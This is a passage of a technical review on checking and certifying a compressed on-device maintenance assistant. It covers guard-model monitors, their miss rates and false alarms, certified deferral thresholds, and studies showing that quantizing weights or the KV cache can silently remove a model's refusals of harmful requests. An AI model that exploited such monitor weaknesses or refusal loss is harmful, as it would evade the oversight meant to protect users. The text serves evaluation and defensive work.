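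Comparing embeddings would take less computation, but it is unreliable for short texts. Koomullil tested whether edits that change the meaning of a text move its embedding further than rewordings do. For short questions, every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding further than every rewording in only 30% of cases with one embedding model and 20% with another. For long paragraphs, this was true in at least 98% of cases. Instructions in a manual are often single sentences, so a version with a missing "not" could score closer to the original than a correct paraphrase does.

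A source check, like the simpler check of numbers and part names, can't detect that an answer comes from the wrong section of the manual.

### Guard models

A guard model, such as those that Lamb and colleagues adapted as judges, can catch faults that no written rule covers. However, the company gets only a statistical limit on the guard's error rate, and the limits that Lamb and colleagues proved were loose. Guard models usually check for content such as weapon instructions, so the company would need to train one on labelled maintenance answers. Because the guard is itself a language model, instructions planted in the text may mislead it too.

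Memory is the guard's main requirement. At 4 bits per weight, a guard with 8 billion parameters needs 4 GB, compared with 1.5 GB for the assistant's own model. One with 1 billion parameters needs 0.5 GB, and the handheld could read its weights once in about 0.01 seconds. Processing the answer and the manual passage would take longer, but the guard produces only one token, so the check should take much less time than generating a second answer.

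### Proof-carrying certificates

Koomullil's source check is part of a larger architecture, published in May 2026, that attaches a machine-checkable record to an output. The record contains a proof that any recipient can check without trusting the software that produced it.

The architecture draws a trust boundary between two layers. Below the boundary are the language model and every judgement that depends on understanding language. Above it, Lean checks the calculations. The certificate for a source check lists the claims, their scores for support and contradiction, the thresholds and the decision, and proves that the decision follows from the scores. It doesn't prove that the scores are right. The certificate names such assumptions openly, and Koomullil identifies five that mathematics cannot remove:

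- Rewordings that should preserve the meaning do so.
- The scores for support and contradiction are correct.
- The list of claims matches the answer.
- The stated confidence in each reasoning step is justified.
- Repeated samples are independent.

An auditor can recheck a certificate without the model's weights or prompt. Rechecking typically takes less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop, and most certificates are only a few kilobytes. Generating a certificate takes longer because the models below the boundary must first produce the scores. Koomullil has specified a combined record for a whole response but has not yet built it in Lean.

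Certificates for actions don't need any of the five assumptions, but they depend on people having written the right rules. In a test with 18 unsafe file operations, the gate blocked 12, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. The gate let six through because the rules were incomplete, although the proofs were sound in every case. Five were deletions within the number the rules allowed, and the other was a file move for which the rules did not check the file's age.

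After an accident with the pump, a certificate would help investigators determine whether a pressure reading, a rule or a support score had been wrong. It would not necessarily prevent the accident, because a dangerous answer can still receive a valid certificate if the scoring model fails to detect a missing "not".

### How miss rates combine

If 1% of the assistant's outputs are faulty and a checker misses 5% of the faulty ones, then

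0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

of all outputs are faulty and get through. That is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

The calculation holds only if the checker misses 5% of the faults that this component makes. Suppose the checker, like a judge model, detects some faults better than others, and misses 2% of invented torque settings but 62% of omitted "nots". On a test set in which 95% of the faults are invented torque settings and the rest are omitted "nots", it misses 5% overall. If the assistant's own faults are half of each kind, it misses 32% of them. Faulty outputs that get through then make up 0.32% of all outputs, more than six times the calculated figure.

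The company therefore has to collect the assistant's own faults. At a fault rate of 1%, it must grade about 20,000 outputs to find 200. If the checker misses 10 of those, its measured miss rate is 5%, but the 95% upper limit is about 8%. The company could then claim that at most about 0.08% of all outputs are faulty and get through, rather than 0.05%. A new model may make different faults, and the company would then have to measure the miss rate again. The freedom to replace the model, which Wan and colleagues describe, requires a checker whose guarantee holds for every possible proposal, and a miss rate measured on one model's mistakes doesn't provide that guarantee.

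Adding a second checker that misses 10% of faults would reduce the rate of undetected faults from 0.05% to 0.005% only if it also misses just 10% of the faults that the first checker let through. That is unlikely if both are built on similar language models. *GURU* (2026) notes that nuclear engineers have the same concern about identical copies of software, which share faults, and that their established defence is to use different designs. Pairing a pressure rule with a source check provides this difference in design, which two guard models trained on the same examples would lack.

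### False alarms

Suppose a handheld gives 50 answers a day, 1% of them faulty, and its source check catches 95% of the faulty ones and wrongly blocks 6.4% of the rest. The check will block one faulty answer about every two days and about three good answers every day, so roughly seven of every eight blocks are false alarms. Technicians may then start to ignore the warnings or look for ways around them. Adding checks increases the false alarms, since three independent checks that each wrongly block 5% of good answers would together block about 14%.

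Control engineers face a similar problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. It lets monitors use machine-learning outputs, which such designs normally prohibit, and derives conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds.

A good fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive. When the check blocks a free-text answer, the handheld can display the relevant page of the manual instead. If the answer was correct, the technician loses only the time it takes to read the page.

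## When should a small model defer instead of answering?

A runtime check blocks an output when it finds a problem. Some wrong outputs, such as a fluent answer from the wrong section of the manual, contain nothing that a check can find. The handheld can avoid some of these errors by deferring, that is, declining to answer and passing the question to a person or another system. To decide when to defer, it needs a numerical estimate of how likely each answer is to be right.

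### A threshold on confidence

In selective prediction, the software gives each answer a confidence score and shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that the component answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if answers with higher scores are right more often.

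A score is calibrated if it matches the observed accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. Suppose the handheld's model answers 100 test questions. It scores 60 of its answers at 95%, but only 48 of those (80%) are right. It scores the other 40 at 80%, but only 24 of those (60%) are right. Both scores are too high, so the company recalibrates them by replacing 95% with 80% and 80% with 60%.

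The scores now match the accuracy, but the company has the same choices as before. It can let the component answer all 100 questions, with 28 errors, or only the 60 with the higher score, with 12 errors. No threshold brings the error rate below 20%, because recalibration hasn't moved any answer from one group to the other. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that any recalibration that keeps distinct scores distinct and in the same order leaves every available combination of coverage and risk unchanged. To separate right answers from wrong ones better, the company needs a score that puts the answers in a different order, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) concludes.

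### Eleven small models

Shen tested whether the confidence figures that small models write beside their answers can be used to decide when to defer. The eleven open models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and were all quantized and run on one laptop. They answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen used 200 questions from each set for calibration and the remaining 1,271 and 617 for testing. Across all the models, this produced 25,168 answers.

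The written confidence figures hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. In every pairing of model and task, the median confidence was between 80% and 100%, even where accuracy was below 30%. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Models with under 2 billion parameters were close to 0.5, and the best pairing reached only 0.655.

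Recalibration could correct the confidence figures but not this weakness. Temperature scaling, which is unrelated to sampling temperature, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The method cannot move a figure from above 50% to below it, so it fails for a model that is always more than 50% confident but wrong most of the time. Eight of the 22 pairings had this problem. Platt scaling avoids it by also shifting all the scores up or down. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 69 percentage points at first, 26 after temperature scaling and 3 after Platt scaling. Its AUROC stayed at 0.516, so even the corrected figures barely helped in deciding which answers to trust.

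Shen then looked for thresholds that would keep selective risk at or below 20%, with 95% confidence. Only three of the 22 pairings had one:

| Model | Task | Error rate if it answers everything | Coverage at the certified threshold | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
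| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a limit of 10%, no pairing had a certified threshold. At 20%, deferral made little difference on the science questions because both models would have met the limit by answering all of them. Deferral mattered only on TruthfulQA, where the 14-billion-parameter model had to decline more than half the questions. No model near the handheld's size was certified.

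### One certificate by hand

Suppose the pump company uses 200 calibration questions. At one threshold the component answers 60 of them and gets 3 wrong, an observed error rate of 5%. The company wants to show that the true rate is at most 20%. If the true rate were exactly 20%, the chance of 3 or fewer errors in 60 answers would be

0.8⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵⁹ + 1,770 × 0.2² × 0.8⁵⁸ + 34,220 × 0.2³ × 0.8⁵⁷ ≈ 0.10%

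A result below 5% would be enough if the company had fixed the threshold before seeing the errors. But it chose the threshold afterwards, and any of the candidate thresholds could have passed by luck. Shen therefore divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the result must be below 0.25%, so 0.10% passes. The company can state with 95% confidence that at most 20% of the answers above this threshold are wrong. With a fourth error, the result would be 0.39%, and the threshold would fail.

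The same arithmetic explains why no model passed at the 10% limit. With 20 candidates, a model that answered all 200 questions could make at most 8 errors (4%) and still pass, and Shen's most accurate model got 8.2% of the science test questions wrong. A model can also miss a certificate through bad luck. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model earned no certificate at 20%, although it got 89.2% of the science test questions right, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At its test error rate, Gemma would be expected to make about 22 errors in 200 questions, close to the 24 allowed at that limit for a model that answers them all.

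For the handheld's limit of 1 wrong command in 1,000 requests, choosing among 20 thresholds would require 5,989 accepted requests without an error, about twice the 2,995 needed with a single fixed threshold.

### New tasks and faulty tests

A certificate covers only questions like those in the calibration set. Shen took thresholds chosen for a 20% error limit on science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model still answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those answers wrong. Recalibrating separately for each task brought the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to within a percentage point of the limit, but Llama's error rate stayed near 50%. The pump company should therefore expect to set a new threshold for each kind of request and whenever it adds a pump with a different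 manual.

Shen also found that the version of TruthfulQA that the study used listed the right option first in all 817 questions, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program scored 24.8%.

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, found a different fault in a free-text version of the same benchmark. Their automatic marking program marked about 60% of the answers from two 3-billion-parameter models as correct, although published scores for such models are below 30%. Marking errors like these can hide a useful confidence signal. Four signals that had worked fairly well on trivia questions, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.89, appeared nearly worthless on this benchmark, at 0.46 to 0.59.

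### Better signals than the written figure

Shen studied written confidence because it is the only signal available when a model returns only text. The pump company can also read the probability of each token. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) compared several signals on factual questions, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Written confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. A score based on how strongly the model favoured one option for the first word of its answer reached 0.82, with no extra generation. A score based on whether ten additional sampled answers agreed in meaning reached 0.79, but required about eleven times as much generation, which would be slow on a handheld.

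A smaller model showed a similar pattern. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.554 for the written confidence of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0.701 for its token probabilities, and about 0.8 for small classifiers applied to its internal activations. The company could certify a threshold on any of these signals, since *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to any uncertainty score.

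A developer would have to compare the signals on their own quantized model. When Mittal and Mittal ranked four signals on trivia questions, the order nearly reversed between their two models. The reversal may be chance, because the models got only 12 and 5 of 200 questions right and the uncertainty ranges overlap, but even then the results give no reason to rely on somebody else's ranking. Gabriel and Wang also warn that they don't expect their score to catch a false answer to which the model assigns a high probability.

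### Removing claims from an answer

A free-text answer may contain nine correct statements and one invented torque setting. Withholding the whole answer would discard the correct statements too. Software can instead use conformal methods to remove the doubtful claims and keep the rest, as Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto did with generated text in 2024.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how to set a threshold for removing uncertain claims from a model's answers. Suppose a company wants 90% of filtered answers to contain no false claim. It collects 99 calibration answers, splits each into claims, gives every claim an uncertainty score and has an oracle mark the false ones. For each answer, it records the lowest uncertainty score of any false claim, since a threshold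 below that score would remove all of them. It uses the tenth lowest of the 99 recorded scores as the threshold. In use, the software removes every claim with a higher score.

The proof relies on symmetry. If a new answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, its recorded score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is above the threshold and the software removes every false claim.

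This 90% is an average over all questions. Rubashevskii and colleagues set a target of 80% in their experiments and found that the share of error-free answers from a 12-billion-parameter model ranged from 65% for questions about artworks to 88% for questions about films. Adapting the threshold to each prompt narrowed the range to 78–81%.

The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the company might have drawn, so its actual set may give a worse threshold. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, state this explicitly for methods that withhold whole answers. Shen's certificate also averages over questions, but its 95% confidence applies to the threshold the company selects.

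Wang and colleagues also construct a case in which an earlier rule, LEC, misses its error target. LEC scans the calibration results for the loosest threshold that looks acceptable. As the threshold loosens, each new right answer improves the result and each wrong one worsens it, so the scan can choose a threshold that looks acceptable only by chance. Their replacement rule searches only a limited distance beyond a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe. When the safety margin is small, it often can't loosen the threshold much.

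At the 80% target, both filtering methods that Rubashevskii and colleagues compared removed more than 80% of the correct claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filtering on models that receive reference text, as the handheld's model does. They point out that an empty answer counts as error-free, so filtering can meet a strict target with useless answers. The share of error-free answers fell below the target when the calibration claims came from a different model, or when the researchers inserted plausible false claims. Adding such claims to the calibration data brought the share back up to the target but left more answers empty.

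Their results on computation are more encouraging for small devices. A source checker with 184 million parameters did about as well as much larger language models. They estimate that it needs 29 to 67 times less computation for one pass than the two language models in that comparison. However, a cloud model split the answers into claims, as in Koomullil's test.

Removing claims from maintenance instructions can create a hazard. If an answer says to close valve 3 and then open the bleed valve, and the software removes the first step as doubtful, the remaining step is correct but dangerous on its own. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension for reasoning that records which claims depend on which others. A similar rule for the handheld would have to withhold the second step as well. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making a doubtful claim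 vaguer instead of deleting it, but a vague torque setting is of little use to a technician.

### When there is nobody to ask

Shen's method passes declined questions to a person. An offline handheld in a basement may be unable to reach anyone, and the technician using it probably asked because they didn't know the answer. Google Cloud describes a more extreme case, a trial medical assistant that Google and NASA built for space crews who may have no doctor on board and limited contact with Earth.

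Refusing is the simplest option, and it works when the task can wait, but it can be harmful when the task can't. Okenla, Maurice and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, evaluated an Android assistant for maternal health in places with poor connections. Their clinical requirements set four levels of response: answer routine questions, ask for clarification when information is missing or conflicting, recommend prompt assessment for a possible warning sign, and send the user to emergency care for symptoms such as severe bleeding. The last two levels refer the user to a clinic and need no network connection to do so. Clinicians accepted 147 of 150 answers, but the median response time on a 6 GB phone was 14.3 seconds, which is long in an emergency.

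Instead of deferring to a human expert, the handheld can show the manual page, as it does for blocked answers, or list the two or three most likely commands and let the technician choose. If it has a connection, it can also ask a larger model. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that passed its least certain steps to a 7-billion-parameter one. Success on 52 tasks rose from 67.3% to 82.7% with 30.8% of the steps passed on, compared with 92.3% when the larger model did everything. A 3-billion-parameter model, the handheld's size, barely benefited. It succeeded on 88.5% of tasks alone, 90.4% when it passed on its least certain steps, and 90.8% when it passed on steps at random. Younesi's method also has no formal guarantee.

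Queueing saves the question until an expert is available. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) show that a system should defer if the expected loss from answering exceeds the expert's time plus the delay the question adds to the queue. If an error takes 200 minutes to repair and the answer is 90% likely to be right, the expected loss is 20 minutes, so the system should defer only if the expert's time and the added delay total less than that. A backlog can therefore make the system accept answers it would otherwise have deferred, and when the queue is full it must accept every answer. That may be reasonable for customer support, but the handheld should refuse to open a pressurised valve however busy the experts are.

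A queue that clears only when the handheld reconnects can't help a technician who needs an answer now, but it can still give the company correct answers to hard questions. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, experts see only the deferred questions, so nobody learns whether the accepted answers were right. The pump company can avoid this by also queueing a random sample of the answers the handheld gave. Otherwise, its experts would never see the mistakes the model made with high confidence.

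## Do test results still hold after the model is compressed and moved to the device?

Developers usually train and test a language model with 16-bit numbers on a server. The pump company would take that model, reduce its weights to 4 bits and run it with different software on a handheld's chip. Each step changes the arithmetic, so results from the original model are only indirect evidence of how the model behaves on the handheld. Researchers have measured effects on behaviour that range from negligible to severe, and the usual quality scores often failed to show how large the effects were.

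### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Four bits can represent 16 different values. Quantization software divides the weights into small blocks and spaces the permitted values in each block according to its largest weight. Suppose a block holds the weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04, and the software stores whole numbers from −7 to 7. The step between permitted values is then 0.70 / 7 = 0.1:

| Original weight | Stored number | Weight the device uses |
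|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.7 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

If the second weight were −2.10, the step would be 0.3, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to 0. One unusually large weight, called an outlier, therefore makes the rest of its block less accurate. In smaller blocks, an outlier affects fewer weights, but the device has to store a step for each block. Storing one 16-bit step for every 64 weights adds about 0.09 GB to a 3-billion-parameter model.

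GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers and phones. Its quantized versions range from Q8_0, with about 8 bits per weight, to Q2_K, with about 2. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, measured a median error per weight of 0.55% for Q8_0 and 30% for Q2_K in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The popular Q4_K_M version keeps some weights at higher precision than others.

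AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round a model's weights, usually to 4 bits. AWQ rescales the weights so that those with the most influence on the model's output for the sample lose less accuracy. GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far. The same method gives different weights with different sample text, so "4-bit" isn't enough to identify a compressed model.

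### Quality scores and refusals

After compressing a model, developers often check only that its answers still resemble reference answers. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality fell by less than 2 percentage points or rose, while the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model refused, fell by 12 to 68 points. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the same size as the handheld's model, AWQ lowered the refusal rate by 23 points and GPTQ by 21, while the quality score changed by less than 1 point. For the 1-billion-parameter version, GPTQ raised the quality score by 8 points and lowered the refusal rate by 68.

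The damage was concentrated in certain formats:

| Format | Combinations tested | Quality kept but refusals down by at least 10 points | Largest change in refusals, as graded by a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

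The last two columns don't quite agree. One Q3_K_S model is counted as losing at least 10 points of refusals, yet the judge model's grades never changed by more than 8.2 points in that format. The paper also counts refusals by searching for typical phrases, and for one model the two measures differ by 65 points. The exact size of each drop is therefore uncertain, but the large losses under AWQ and GPTQ appear in both measures, and using a second judge model didn't change the category of any of the nine combinations.

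The tests were also limited to models with no more than about 7 billion parameters and to single-message requests in English. No person checked the judges' grades.

Kadadekar also proposes a screening index, which measures how the wording of refusals changes after compression. It combines how often the most common opening occurs, how many openings are unique, how varied the openings are, and how long the refusals are. A model scores high if it began nearly every refusal with "I can't help with that" before compression and begins each one differently afterwards. With a cut-off of 0.10, the index flagged all nine combinations and one borderline case for full safety testing, and put 23 of the 45 compressed models in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar set the cut-off on the same data, and a team with other models would have to recalibrate it. The index also needs the model's responses to harmful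 requests, so it mainly saves the work of grading them.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found smaller and less uniform effects in Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of deceptive requests that the model carried out from 43% to 54%. It also raised compliance with unsafe requests from 14.7% to 19.0%, while 8-bit rounding and AWQ lowered it slightly. With 300 prompts per test, the changes in unsafe compliance could easily be due to chance, but the 11-point rise for deceptive requests is unlikely to be.

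Their test of a 1.7-billion-parameter version shows how a safety score can mislead. After plain 4-bit rounding, the model's measured compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78%, but the share of its responses that were repetitive nonsense also rose, from 3% to 42%. A judge model may count such text as compliance because it contains no refusal. Some attacks also work only on compressed models, which supports the recommendation in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) to evaluate security on the version that a company ships.

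### Compressing the model's working memory

Besides the weights, the device stores the model's intermediate results for every token, known as the key-value cache. In a model with 28 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, a 4,000-token prompt takes up

28 × 2,048 × 4,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.46 GB

at 16 bits, so engineers have good reason to quantize the cache on a phone too.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the KV cache of eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits. They counted the harmful requests that each model had refused before compression but answered afterwards. They also measured perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but it answered 15.2% of the requests it had refused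 before. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered only 0.8% of them at 4 bits. Gemma 2 kept nearly all its refusals down to 3 bits but lost 92% of them at 2 bits.

The explanation resembles the example of the four weights. A few positions in the cache hold very large numbers, which set the rounding step for the rest. In some models, the signals that lead to a refusal are among the small numbers, so rounding erases them. Perplexity barely changes because it averages over everything the model represents.

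This suggests a repair. Software can give each group of 64 positions its own step, or keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues choose between these with a diagnostic that takes about 35 minutes of computing on a graphics processor (GPU). Five of their nine main results show the range:

| Model | Bits in the cache | Refusals lost | Refusals lost after repair | Extra cache memory |
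|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2 | 91.8% | 2.7% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion | 3 | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | about 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 3% |

The repair recovered between 52% and 98% of the lost refusals in the eight models that had lost a substantial share. Its downside was greatest for Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model and the closest to the handheld's model.

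### Losing the ability to say "unknown"

For the handheld's safety, it matters more that the model chooses "no command" when a technician is only chatting, and admits when the manual has no answer, than that it refuses to help with a bomb. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested a related ability. They gave three models 12,148 questions about people that didn't include enough information to answer, such as which of two people did something. The right answer was always "unknown", so any other answer was a guess, often based on a stereotype.

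On some questions, the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts. With 4-bit weights, the models gave it at least once for 2.2% to 5.6% of these questions, and with 3-bit weights for 6% to 21%. Perplexity rose by 2.8% to 10.5% at 4 bits. The average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76% at 16 bits to 63% at 3 bits.

Part of this increase could be due to chance, because the selected questions had no stereotyped answers at first, so the number could only rise. This effect is probably small, since the 8-bit models gave new stereotyped answers to at most 0.9% of the questions. A question about two strangers is very different from one about a valve, but the result is a reason to include many test requests for which the handheld should do nothing.

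### Where compression changed little

Mild compression often does no measurable harm. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two 8-bit methods that adjust to each input changed the share of safe responses to harmful English requests by about 1 percentage point or less, and sometimes increased it. Fairness scores for the Qwen model mostly improved after compression. These results are consistent with Kadadekar's, which showed no serious problems at Q5_K_M or above.

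The number of bits is still a poor guide to whether test results will hold. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, a Gemma model compressed with SmoothQuant, another 8-bit method, produced only invalid or irrelevant text. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model lost 30% of its refusals with an 8-bit cache format from widely used server software, but 0.2% with simulated 8-bit rounding to evenly spaced values.

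The effect of compression on safety also depends on the language. With the 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, the share of safe responses changed by −4.6 to +0.7 percentage points in English, but fell by 1 to 8 points in Korean and 1 to 17 in Arabic. If some technicians speak Korean to the handheld, English tests of the compressed model would be weak evidence about the answers they get.

AWQ caused large losses in Kadadekar's tests, modest losses in Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, and none in Agnihotri and colleagues' test of unsafe requests. The studies used different models and compressed files, so we can't tell from them which factor caused the different results. The company therefore has to test the exact compressed file its handheld will run.

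### What repairs achieve

Al Hakim and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. They calculate which weights most affect fairness and safety, keep those at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. In their main tests they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, which gives an average of

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight,

or 4.2 GB for a 3-billion-parameter model instead of 1.5 GB. Keeping 20% would take 2.4 GB. It preserved much of the benefit in their tests on one model, but lowered that model's accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test by about 2.5 points.

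Some of the improvements are too large to count as preservation. The original Llama model responded safely to 15% of harmful Korean requests, and the protected version to 66%. Because its behaviour changed this much, a company would have to check that the protected version hadn't become less willing to answer ordinary questions.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair damage from fine-tuning. While rounding to 8 bits, it adjusts the rounding to move the model's internal responses to harmful requests away from its responses to harmless ones. Averaged over five training sets, the rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and the main-task score dropped by less than a point. Four of the five sets contained deliberately malicious examples. The clean set is closer to what a pump company would use, and there the rate started at only 3.1% and fell to 0.8%.

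These methods repair the behaviour that their designers measured, which is mostly refusal. The results don't show whether they would also restore a model's ability to tell valve 3 from valve 8. Each method also produces a new model, which has to be tested again from the start.

### Why two chips can give different answers

Even with identical weights and a temperature of zero, two devices can produce different text. Computers store most non-whole numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the result of a sum depends on its order. With three digits:

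(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

A language model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, and each type of chip divides these sums among its processors differently, so the scores differ very slightly between chips. This only matters when the two best tokens are almost tied. If CLOSE scores 3.02 and STOP 3.00 on one chip, a shift of 0.03 on another is enough to put STOP first, and every later token then depends on that different choice.

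Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured both quantities on three types of server GPU. Most tokens were nowhere near a tie, but in about 1% of cases the gap between the two best scores was below 0.1, which means that the best token was at most about 10% more likely than the second. With 16-bit arithmetic, moving to another GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063. For small values of x, the share of tokens with a gap below x was between 0.06x and 0.17x, depending on the model. Half of the shifts widen the gap, so the chance of a flip is roughly

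½ × 0.06 × 0.063 ≈ 0.2% to ½ × 0.17 × 0.063 ≈ 0.5% per token.

For a 60-token answer, this gives a chance of about 11% to 28% that two GPUs produce different text. On mathematics and science problems with longer answers, Cooper and colleagues found that at least one pair of GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of the problems. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the range was 31% to 87%.

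Commands should be much more stable than these figures suggest, because they are short and the model is usually sure of them. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly on NVIDIA and Huawei chips while varying the other requests run alongside them. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 moved much less. If the pump company has recorded the margin between the top two commands for each test request, it can use the narrow margins to identify which commands could change on another chip.

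### The effect of the runtime software

The program that runs the model can matter more than the chip. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models with several programs, keeping the weights, GPU and prompts the same and the temperature at zero. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 78.5% of a set of word problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for personal computers. The rate at which it resisted attempts to make it produce forbidden content varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs.

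Rounding accounts for only part of these differences. Pape and colleagues traced some of them to default settings, which a careful user could correct, that change the scores before the program picks a token. Without Ollama, the spread on the word problems would have been about 5 points. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it was 0.4 points even with Ollama included. Similar averages can still hide changes in individual answers, and the programs often disagreed on more questions than the difference in accuracy would suggest.

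### Phone and laptop chips

The chips in edge devices can also change test results. *I-Parakeet* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that uses only whole numbers and runs on a phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a processor specialised for machine learning. Whole-number sums come out the same in any order, which removes one source of variation. Even so, the recogniser got 4.97% of words wrong on the phone and 5.32% in the developers' simulator, because the NPU looks up one mathematical function in a built-in table, while the simulator approximates it with a formula. The NPU version was 7.5 times faster than a 16-bit version on the conventional processor (CPU), but its word error rate was 1.2 percentage points higher, which would matter on a handheld that takes spoken commands.

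*Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU* (2026) compares the three processors of one laptop chip in a system that answers questions from documents. The graphics software had a fault that affected the model that ranks passages, so the researchers kept that model on the NPU throughout. A company that tested such a system only on the CPU would not find the fault. Dai and Fan report a subtler difference in llama.cpp. Given the same file of 16-bit weights, it adds up the products in 16 bits on an ARM processor, the type found in most phones, but in 32 bits on an ordinary PC processor.

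Divergence figures measured on servers don't apply to such chips. A company that sells handhelds with two different chips can measure divergence directly by running the same recorded requests on both.

### The price of identical output

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference (2025)* tested twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and number of simultaneous requests, and found that outputs diverged far less with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Its remedy, LayerCast, stores most weights at 16 bits but calculates in 32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, LayerCast reduced the share of problems whose output text differed to at most 0.51%.

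LayerCast makes a 32-bit copy of the weights for each calculation, so the chip reads twice as much data. A handheld doing the same with 4-bit weights would read eight times as much, and a 60-token answer would take more than 14 seconds instead of 1.8. Cooper and colleagues avoid the copies by converting the weights inside the processor, and they also fix the order of the sums. Their version gave identical text in eleven of twelve tests and differed on 0.08% of problems in the other. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but that doesn't make it faster than ordinary software. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a lower-overhead fix for differences between precisions. It adds less than 4% to the delay when a server GPU handles up to four requests at once, but doesn't guarantee identical text.

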